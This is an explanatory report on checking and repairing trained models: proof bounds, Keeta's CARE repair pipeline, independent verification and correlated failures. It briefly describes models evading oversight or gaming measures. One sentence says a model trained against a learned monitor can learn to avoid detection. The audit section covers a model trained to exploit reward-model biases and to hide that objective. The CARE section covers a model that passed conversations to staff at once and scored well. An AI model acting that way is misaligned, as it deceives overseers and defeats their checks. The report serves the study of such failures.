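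The two programs should also compute their bounds with different code. For example, De Palma's training code and α,β-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library, so α,β-CROWN would not give a fully independent check.

### Why a proof survives training and a score may not

Training on a measurement often makes it less trustworthy, but a sound bound is an exception. Let θ stand for the network's weights and U(θ) for the verifier's upper bound on the output. Soundness means that:

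highest output of the network with weights θ ≤ U(θ), for every θ

Training adjusts θ to make U(θ) small. The inequality holds for every θ, including the trained one. If U(θ) is at most 0.6, the output never exceeds 0.6, no matter how much training lowered the bound.

A score from a sample has no such guarantee, because training or tuning on the sample favours networks that happen to do well on it. Similarly, a model trained against a learned monitor can learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

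Certified accuracy combines proofs about individual test images with an estimate of how the network will do on new ones. Choosing settings on the test images leaves the proofs valid, so the network still gives the right answer throughout the region around each certified image. But it makes the estimate for new images too high, as Kaulen and colleagues found by choosing the settings on separate images.

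The guarantee no longer holds if the bounding code has a bug. Training moves towards any weights for which the code computes a low bound, even if that bound is wrong, so it may trigger a bug that ordinary use rarely would. ART's proof comes from the same bounds that guided its training, so a developer should confirm it with a different verifier before relying on it.

### Choosing a design

A separate check alone is better when the model comes from someone else, when the requirements are likely to change, or when a verifier can already decide the property for an ordinarily trained network. It also avoids reducing the accuracy of networks that are already safe, as the nine safe aircraft networks show.

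Building the property into training makes sense when the developer controls the training, knows the property in advance and keeps getting undecided results from verification. The property should also matter enough to justify the lost accuracy. The developer should measure that loss on the actual task, since it ranged from less than one point on digits to about 40 points on photographs. Where possible, a separate verifier should still do the final check, especially when someone outside the company has to rely on the result.

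Training against a requirement can still improve the behaviour of models too large to verify, but the evidence will come from tests. The developer should keep some of those tests out of training and tuning.

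## A customer-service language model with separate inspection, repair and release

Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, uses a language model to handle complaints about missing items, late couriers and refunds. No verifier can prove that such a model treats every customer correctly, so the developer has to look for failures in real conversations and judge repairs by tests. *CARE*, short for Customer-service Agent Retrospective and Evolve (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), describes a pipeline that does this in separate steps.

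Keeta wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with CARE-31B, a 31-billion-parameter model that it runs itself. The team first trained an open model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on roughly 15,000 of the old system's conversations. It then repaired the model in five rounds between August and October 2026, each based on failures of the version then serving customers.

### Following one failure

On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that Keeta had taken payment for an order but never confirmed it. The system suggested an older order from a different merchant. The customer named the right merchant, but the agent looked up the older order and reported that it had arrived. When the customer corrected it again, the agent acknowledged the mix-up, then showed the older order again. The customer confirmed that order, and the conversation ended with a transfer to human staff before the agent had checked the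 right one.

**Inspection.** A screening model ranks conversations by the visible evidence of a fault. The full analysis covers the highest-ranked conversations, some borderline ones, and some low-scoring or rare ones that might reveal new kinds of failure. An analyst model links each claim to a place in the log, and a reviewer model tests the analysis against company policy. Here the reviewer confirmed that the agent had worked on the wrong order. The inspection took 18.5 minutes.

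Review can also clear a suspicious conversation. Another customer was angry about a missing refund, got no information about it and saw the wrong order on the screen. But the software had found no order number, and Keeta's instructions then allow the agent only to ask which order the customer means. The reviewer rejected the first analysis and accepted a corrected one that found no fault. Cases with insufficient evidence count as inconclusive and cannot be used for training.

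**Attribution.** The next step is to decide whether to change the model or something around it, such as its instructions or a tool. The wrong-order case is ambiguous because the agent's first mistake was to report on the older order, but the tool that identifies the order had also returned the older one. Under the pipeline's rules, a case goes to the engineers if the earliest defect is in a tool, even if the model made mistakes later. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether this case went to them.

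**Repair.** If the fault had been attributed to the model, the pipeline would have cut the conversation off just before the agent's first wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, would have proposed the smallest change that corrected that decision. The corrected reply could have been a request to select the order from the merchant the customer had named. It could not have mentioned desserts, because the customer didn't say what they had ordered until the next message. A separate step verifies that the fault was the model's own, and that the repair corrects it, changes nothing else and follows the policy in force on the day.

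**Admission to training.** The team limits near-identical repairs, keeping at most two for a typical repeated situation in which customers ask for a human. It also confirms that the input to the model being trained does not include the diagnosis. The last round used 280 repairs.

**Release.** Each new version goes through a fixed test of simulated conversations, which the inspection procedure checks for failures. If its combined score is at least as high as the current version's, it serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves others. A person must approve the final release.

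The pipeline restricts what each step can use:

| Step | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and review | The conversation, tool results, order records and policy | The name of the model that replied, or earlier quality labels |
| Attribution | The full record, recent changes to instructions and tools, and the training coverage of similar cases | No restriction reported |
| Repair proposer | The input at the wrong decision, the wrong output, the diagnosis and the policy of that day | Permission to use later facts in the repair |
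| Model in training | The input at the wrong decision | The diagnosis, the repair and the rest of the conversation |
| Model in the simulation | Its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its own queries | The hidden order records and the pass criteria |
| Simulated user | A goal, some initial knowledge and whatever the agent has shown | The order records and the pass criteria |
| Human approver | Not reported | Not reported |

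### Deciding whether the model is to blame

When a fault lies in a tool, training the model on it teaches the model to work around the broken tool. The reliable way to locate a fault is to replay the conversation and change one part at a time. In the wrong-order case, an engineer could make the tool return no order. If the agent then asked which order the customer meant, that would show that the tool's answer contributed to the failure. The engineer could also keep the wrong answer and substitute another model. If that model detected the mismatch, that would show that CARE-31B contributed too. Jiang and colleagues use such replays "where feasible" and allow labels for multiple or unknown causes.

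The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model's instructions, run its tools and manage its memory. On 45 programming tasks, Kimi K2.7 averaged 49% with one harness and 11% with another. MiniMax M3 scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash with the first harness but lower with the second, so a team testing with only one harness could have blamed the wrong model.

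In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant had become less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it took more than a week to find. Retraining the model on those complaints would have addressed the wrong component.

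Language models are unreliable at this kind of diagnosis. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 270 failed runs of agents that work with images. The model scored 36 to 40 out of 100 for locating the error that led to the failure, but 61 to 76 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence. A well-documented diagnosis can therefore point to the wrong step, and a pipeline that cuts the conversation at the diagnosed step would then cut it in the wrong place. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the cause in 39% of the updates that the researchers reviewed on a customer-service benchmark.

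Neither figure measures CARE's error rate. Many of the image tasks took more than 100 steps. The agents in the second study had no information on whether they had succeeded, whereas CARE's attribution starts from a reviewed failure. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate their attribution is or how many failures it assigned to each cause.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning failed

The team tried three ways of training on the same repairs, starting from the fourth repaired version, V4. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce each repair word for word. The resulting model called tools without stopping, and the team ended the attempt after a trial on a single case. Preference training taught the model to favour the repair over the original wrong output. This version passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases because it handed customers to human staff in its first reply.

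The method that worked, on-policy self-distillation, has three steps:

1. The model writes a new reply to the original input.
2. A frozen copy of the same model receives that input together with the diagnosis and the verified repair. At each point in the reply, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

The penalty at each point is:

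max(0, Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v)))

Here p is the model's probability for token v, q is the copy's, and the sum covers the copy's 32 most likely tokens. If the copy gives "Which" a probability of 0.9 and "Your" 0.1, while the model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is about 1.15 and training raises the model's probability for "Which". Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two start with the same probabilities, so the penalty starts at zero.

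Fine-tuning on a fixed text penalises every token to which the model gives a probability below 1. If the repair contains a word that needs no correction, and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the penalty is still −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Jiang and colleagues argue that a few hundred repairs are too few to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable under the changes these penalties cause. Ordinary fine-tuning had worked in the initial training, which used about fifty times as many examples.

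The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, though it is plausible. Jiang and colleagues gave all three methods the same repairs and training budget, but they don't report trying gentler settings or mixing in old conversations to preserve earlier behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) offers outside support, finding that a similar method learned new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less.

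The preference-trained model also exposed a weakness in the inspection. Its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, slightly lower than the 1.97% of the version Keeta released, because it had little chance to make mistakes in conversations it handed over at once. On the inspection score alone, it would have ranked above the released version, although it was useless to most customers.

### Results over five rounds

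V0 is the model before any repairs. The combined score is the average of the simulation pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed failure.

| Version | Confirmed failures | Simulated cases passed | Combined score | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 6.42% | 93.0% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
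| V3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | 96.10 | |

Confirmed failures fell mainly in the first and last rounds. Over the 559 test cases, they fell from about 36 to 11, a drop too large to be sampling error alone. But the team did not re-review the batch containing those 11 under its later rulings, and one further case remained undecided. The team also chose V5 as the best of four candidates on the same test, and reusing held-out cases in this way may slightly overstate its performance. That choice doesn't explain the improvement, since all four candidates had between 10 and 16 confirmed failures, compared with 23 for V4.

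Simulation accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, a gain of only about six cases. V5 passed about six fewer cases than V4, which the combined score allowed because confirmed failures fell by 12. Jiang and colleagues report only the net change, so the number of regressions could be higher.

Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars. V5 scored 1.73 points higher than GPT-5.4 (p = 0.47), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +6 points. "Parity" here means no clear difference was found, and V5 could still be a few points worse. The gains in speed and cost are clearer. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter, and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, excluding research and additional staff.

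A poor result in the online comparison does not seem to have ruled a version out. V1 trailed GPT-5.4 by eight points, a wider gap than V0's, yet it became the basis for V2. Jiang and colleagues give no minimum result that a version must reach with real customers.

### What separates training from scoring

Training uses failures from live conversations, while scoring uses simulated conversations, so the cases are separate. The standard of judgment is shared, however, because the inspection that scores a new version uses the same procedure and prompts as the inspection that finds failures for training. An external frontier model inspects the live conversations, attributes the failures and constructs the repairs. The "independent" reviewer is a separate step, but Jiang and colleagues do not say that it uses a different model from the analyst.

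If the inspection wrongly treats a harmless phrase as a fault, training will teach CARE-31B to avoid the phrase, and its score in the final inspection will improve. If the inspection overlooks a real fault, training won't correct it and the score won't count it. GPT-5.4 had no training on these judgments, so the comparison of 1.97% with 4.60% is biased in favour of CARE-31B. A judge may also give higher scores to models that learned from a related model, as *Preference Leakage* (2025) found, and CARE-31B learned from GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs.

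The simulation result is partly outside this circle, because a refund counts only if the simulated system carried it out, whatever the agent told the customer. But the test is based on the same company policy, and a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators too cooperative, which inflated the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to nine points, far more than CARE-31B's gain of 1.1. Keeta has not yet measured how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones.

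Customer ratings are the only published measure of quality that depends on neither the inspection nor the simulator. They are sparse, and customers cannot always tell whether the agent followed the rules, so one who receives a forbidden refund may well give five stars. Keeta also monitors how often the agent transfers customers to human staff, but Jiang and colleagues do not publish the figures. These figures matter because an agent can avoid mistakes by transferring difficult conversations to staff, as the preference-trained model shows.

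### What an outside assessor would still need

Keeta ran every stage, and its staff and their co-authors reported the results. The most useful outside check would be for people who speak the customers' languages to judge the simulated conversations of V0, V5 and GPT-5.4 without knowing which model produced them. There are fewer than 1,700 conversations, and the reviewers should read them all, because any failure the screening model misses counts in the tested model's favour. Jiang and colleagues describe the published rate as conservative and have not yet compared the inspection with human judgment across languages.

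The assessor would also need the exact versions of the judge, its prompts and the screening model used to produce each score. The screening model learns from earlier verdicts, so a change in the inspection could be mistaken for a change in CARE-31B. Some published rates, including 6.42% and 4.60%, do not match any whole number of cases out of 559, so the assessor should ask for the raw counts.

To check how failures were attributed, the assessor would need the number assigned to each cause and would have to repeat a sample of the replays, changing one component at a time. A new simulation test that the team had not used to choose between candidates would show whether the gains carry over. It should include earlier versions of the company's policy, because CARE-31B is supposed to follow whichever version it receives and Keeta has not tested this.

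The online comparison is missing the number of ratings, how Keeta divided customers between the two models, and each model's transfer rate. The release decision needs its own record, with the required results, any versions Keeta rejected and the evidence the approver saw. Jiang and colleagues consider a replacement successful only if the new model commits no more serious violations, such as prohibited actions, than the old one under every set of instructions and tools. They do not publish either model's rate of serious violations.

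## Who should do the checking

Keeta ran every step of its pipeline itself. Results like these are more credible if the people who check the model did not train it and do not gain from its release. How much this separation helps depends on what the checkers still share with the developers.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, divides independence into three parts:

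- **Technical:** the checkers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it first.
- **Managerial:** an organisation separate from the developers decides what to examine, how and when. It can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot end an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

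The standard describes five common arrangements, which provide these to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified: the main contractor manages the checkers | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated: outside checkers work closely with developers to give quick feedback | Partial | Full | Full |
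| Internal: the developer's own staff check, preferably people who did not build the system | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded: checkers work inside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

For a trained model, technical independence also covers data and software libraries. An outside laboratory has full managerial independence, but it has much less technical independence if it tests the model on the developer's test set or verifies it with the library the developer used in training.

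### What aviation rules require

Aviation software rules require less independence than the classical arrangement, and only for some tasks. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, verification is independent if someone other than an item's developer, or sometimes a tool, verifies it. In quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to make developers correct what is wrong. More objectives require independence when a failure could cause more harm.

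| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more that need independence. A colleague at the next desk can often provide this independence, because the definition does not require a separate manager or budget.

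The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades its objectives for machine learning in a similar way. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, EASA expects applicants to satisfy some objectives "with independence", depending on how critical the system is. Applicants should also keep separate datasets for training, validation and testing, and ensure that outside parties, especially the approving authorities, can audit the system. For now, EASA intends to accept machine learning in aircraft only at level C or below. Ordinary software at level C needs independence for just five objectives, so if machine learning follows the same pattern, the first systems approved will be those for which the least independent checking is required.

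EASA is still developing formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed questions for aviation authorities to consider, including what an authority can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

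The industry standard that should supply detailed methods, ARP6983 / ED-324, is also unfinished. In August 2025, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The draft covers, up to level C, models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

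Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the draft treats verification as a separate process. The same person could still carry out verification and other activities. They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. That emphasis affects who can do the checking, because evidence about the process comes mainly from the developer's records, whereas an outsider who has the deployed model can measure its errors on new data.

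### How AMLAS and SMIRK handle independence

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Its requirements are stricter about keeping verification data separate than about who does the verification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development, and also requires a log of the measures that kept the verification data from the developers.

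The method uses three sets of data. Developers train on one and use another to compare candidate models as often as they like. They never see the third, the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who could see it would be likely to work around its particular cases instead of improving the model more generally.

AMLAS does not specify how separate a model's developers and verifiers must be. In a note, Hawkins and colleagues say that independence should be proportionate to the model's criticality and may require separate teams or organisations. But notes in AMLAS only clarify the requirements, so two colleagues on one team could claim to comply if the one verifying the model kept the verification data secret from the one training it. AMLAS still has some official standing, since the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists it alongside EASA's guidance.

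In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though SMIRK was designed for a very limited set of driving conditions. In their account, the most important rule for the verification stage is that the verification data must not have influenced training in any way.

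This rule makes the test results more believable, but it doesn't make the checkers independent. The same project developed the system and wrote the argument for its safety. Its ten authors came from six organisations, which provides some separation, but the project's stated aim was to demonstrate a complete safety case. An assessor whose job was to find flaws in the argument would have had a different incentive.

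Separating the training images from the verification images does not remove the errors they share if both come from the same simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, which teach the model when not to react.

Borg and colleagues published both SMIRK and its safety case under an open-source licence. This is the strongest point in SMIRK's favour, because a sceptic can examine the safety case and test the system without relying on the project's account of who did what.

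### What happened when banks used separate validators

Banks have long used separate validators for the statistical models that estimate their risks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for validation by people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. These validators needed incentives to challenge the model, the competence to do so and enough influence to get it changed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. In April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI.

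Separate validators can still fail, as JPMorgan Chase found in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office wanted a new model to estimate how much its credit portfolio could lose in a day. A separate Model Review Group approved the model in January, and the office's reported risk fell by about half.

The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when its author had meant to use their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably halved the measured volatility. The reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the office, and there was some evidence that pressure from the office had made them hurry. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, though the faulty model was only one of several causes.

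The reviewers belonged to a separate group, but they relied on the developer's tests, and the developer influenced their schedule. They therefore lacked much of the technical and managerial independence that IEEE 1012 defines.

Broader evidence comes from loans that several banks make jointly. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares different banks' risk estimates for the same loan, so differences between borrowers can't explain the results. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, which reduces the capital that regulators require them to hold. Internal controls, including validation, had evidently not removed the effect of the incentive to report lower risk.

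Neither source shows how much worse the models would have been without validators. Public cases also make validation look worse than it is, because a bank has little reason to announce that its validators stopped a bad model.

### Dividing the duties

The following division suits a company that trains a model, checks it and repairs it.

| Duty | Who should do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Write the property | People responsible for preventing the harm, with experts in the task | Developers can comment but cannot change it, and every version stays on record |
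| Hold the verification data | The checking team | Developers have no access, and a log records every use |
| Diagnose a failure | Developers, with a checker reviewing the diagnosis | The checker can ask for a replay with one component changed |
| Repair the model, data or reward | Developers | They work only from failures that the checkers have disclosed |
| Recheck the repaired model | A checker who did not propose the repair | The check covers every property and uses the exact version for release |
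| Approve release | A manager outside development who has the power to refuse | The manager sees every attempt, undecided result and regression |

Writing the property requires knowledge from both developers and safety engineers. In one AMLAS example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing, so the box its model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Developers know whether 10% is achievable, but a safety engineer has to judge whether it is accurate enough for the car to brake in time. Developers who set the limit alone may choose whatever the current model can meet.

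Similar decisions can be hidden in the training code. Borg and colleagues found that the formula for choosing between candidate models encoded essential trade-offs. For a braking system, it might determine how many unnecessary stops to accept for each additional pedestrian detected. The people who write the property should therefore approve this formula too.

Developers should do the diagnosis because they know the system, but they may prefer the explanation with the easiest fix. A checker can ask for a replay like those in Keeta's pipeline and doesn't need to produce a competing diagnosis.

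The person who approves the release should see the result for each property separately. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) divides the work into development, verification and validation, quality assurance, and configuration management. Each process produces its own evidence, and a weighted formula combines their scores into a single number. Unless each process also has a minimum score, thorough paperwork could make up for poor verification results.

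A team of three can keep the most important roles separate. One person trains and repairs the model. Another holds the verification data and checks the model. The third, who answers for any harm the product causes, writes the property and approves the release. The main weakness is that the third person could relax the property to meet a deadline, so someone outside the team should review any change to it.

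### When the checker designs the repair

A checker who has studied a failure often has a good idea of how to fix it. But if the checker helps design the repair and then judges it, they are partly judging their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. They may want the repair to succeed, and any misunderstanding behind it will probably affect the recheck too.

If a checker uses the driving chain from the earlier sections to recommend a lower collision probability, the recheck will pass because it uses the same chain. Someone new to the problem would be more likely to ask whether the car's brakes can achieve that probability.

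The risk depends on how much judgment the recheck involves. Who designed the repair matters little if a separate program confirms a proof certificate, but far more if a language model scores its own repairs.

EASA applies a similar principle to software tools. Its 2026 conference paper explains that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Developers can therefore use an experimental repair program as long as they check its results with a non-experimental method. This reasoning fails if the repair program checks its own results.

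The checker can safely give developers the failing input, the violated property and the range of acceptable outputs, since none of these determines how to change the model. If the checker recommends particular weights, training examples or rewards, a different person should recheck the model.

### How much to tell developers about a failure

To repair failures, developers need information about them, but every case they see becomes less useful as a test. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues want verification data kept from developers, but also expect counterexamples from formal verification to guide later changes to the model, the data or the requirements.

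For a formal property, the checker can disclose every counterexample, because the next proof has to cover every input in scope anyway.

For tests, there are several options:

| What developers learn | What they can do with it | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to try again | Very little information leaks |
| The kind of failure, such as "pedestrians at dusk" | Collect new data of that kind | The cases remain useful, though developers know where to concentrate |
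| The exact failing cases | Reproduce the fault and find its cause | The checker has to replace these cases |

Giving developers some of the failures and withholding the rest often works best. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 40 images taken at dusk. The checker gives developers 20 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the other 20. After the repair, the detector gets all 20 disclosed images right but only 9 of the 20 withheld ones. If the repair had corrected the underlying problem, the two results should have been similar. The gap suggests that the repair mostly taught the detector those particular images.

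Before a release decision, the checker needs to test the repaired model on the full verification set as well as the withheld failures. The old model got all of those failures wrong, so they can't show whether the repair broke anything that worked before.

An urgent danger justifies more disclosure. If a fault could injure someone this week, the checker should immediately hand over every relevant case and collect new ones afterwards.

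### What access assessors need

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| The model satisfies a formal property | The weights, the property file, and a certificate or enough computing power to repeat the proof |
| The failure rate on a defined task is low | The release version, with permission to run many new cases |
| A repair broke nothing important | The versions from before and after the repair |
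| A data repair removed only faulty records | Both datasets and the reason for each change |
| The model has no hidden objective | Weights, internal activity and training data, and even these may not be enough |

The last claim is different because nobody can list in advance every behaviour to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in 2025, tested how well auditors cope with this. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, according to invented documents in its training data, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Further training taught the model not to reveal this objective when asked.

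Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They analysed the model's internal activity, searched the training data and used prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The result supports giving assessors deeper access, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also be due to less skill or bad luck. The exercise was probably easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents describing the biases. A real developer's data may contain no such clues.

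In 2026, outside assessors of the most advanced models still mostly receive what the developer agrees to provide. Some have had more access than usual. For example, when METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it saw the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. Because this information was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published report. METR therefore gained technical insight but lost some managerial independence, which includes the freedom to report without the developer's approval.

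The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets a higher standard for developers who sign it. It calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases and for access suited to the evaluation, which can include access to a model's internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) concluded that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. It proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

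Aviation regulators can make approval depend on the evidence they receive. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The company first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The system only advised the pilot and was at level D, the lowest in the table of software levels. The evidence was still the developer's account of its own model, but the FAA could withhold approval until it was satisfied.

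### What independence costs

The most obvious drawback of independent checking is delay. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, where developers repeatedly change data and retrain, and aviation standards, under which development moves through documented phases. If a repair takes 20 attempts and each independent check takes three working days, checking every attempt adds 60 working days. If developers run the same kind of verifier themselves and submit only promising versions, three independent checks might be enough, adding nine working days. The independent team should still receive the record of all 20 attempts.

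Separate checkers may also lack knowledge that the developers have, for example that one camera often produced blurred images or that a careless contractor supplied a particular group of labels. They could then miss the most likely failures. Developers should therefore give checkers a list of suspected weaknesses, but checkers should not share their test cases with developers.

Outside expertise can be hard to find. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but firms that offer third-party assurance were a relatively small part of it and faced many barriers. An independent assessor who understands little about the model may simply accept the developer's explanations.

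An outside assessor may also depend on the developer for future work. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

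Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new arrangement made such false passes far less common, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system alone. AI developers could adopt the same combination by paying into a fund run by a regulator or industry body. That body would choose the assessor and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests.

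## Whether separate checks fail separately

An assessor with separate managers, funding and data can still misread a requirement in the same way as the developers. Organisational independence removes some reasons to overlook a fault, but it doesn't make the two parties' mistakes statistically independent. Their mistakes are independent only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

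Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the share of faults that get past both only if the checks miss faults independently. If the developers' tests and a separate check each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both, and the separate check catches nothing that the tests missed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

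The classic experiment on this question concerns software that runs several versions of a program and takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

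Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of these tests eight programs failed. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

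Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification.

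The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. It showed that extra versions can help less than you would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities, but it did not show that they are useless.

AI coding agents also make shared mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

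Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared across tools and languages. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed 419.

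### Why separate checks miss the same faults

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how people who work separately can fail together. Some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that half of all faults are easy to find, so that each of two checks misses 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each check misses 18%. Each check then misses 10% of faults overall. Even if the checks err independently on any particular fault, the share that both miss is:

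½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.18² = 0.0164

Together, the two checks miss 1.64% of faults, rather than the 1% they would miss if they failed independently. A fault that check A has missed has a 90% chance of being a hard one, so check B misses 16.4% of those faults, compared with 10% of faults in general.

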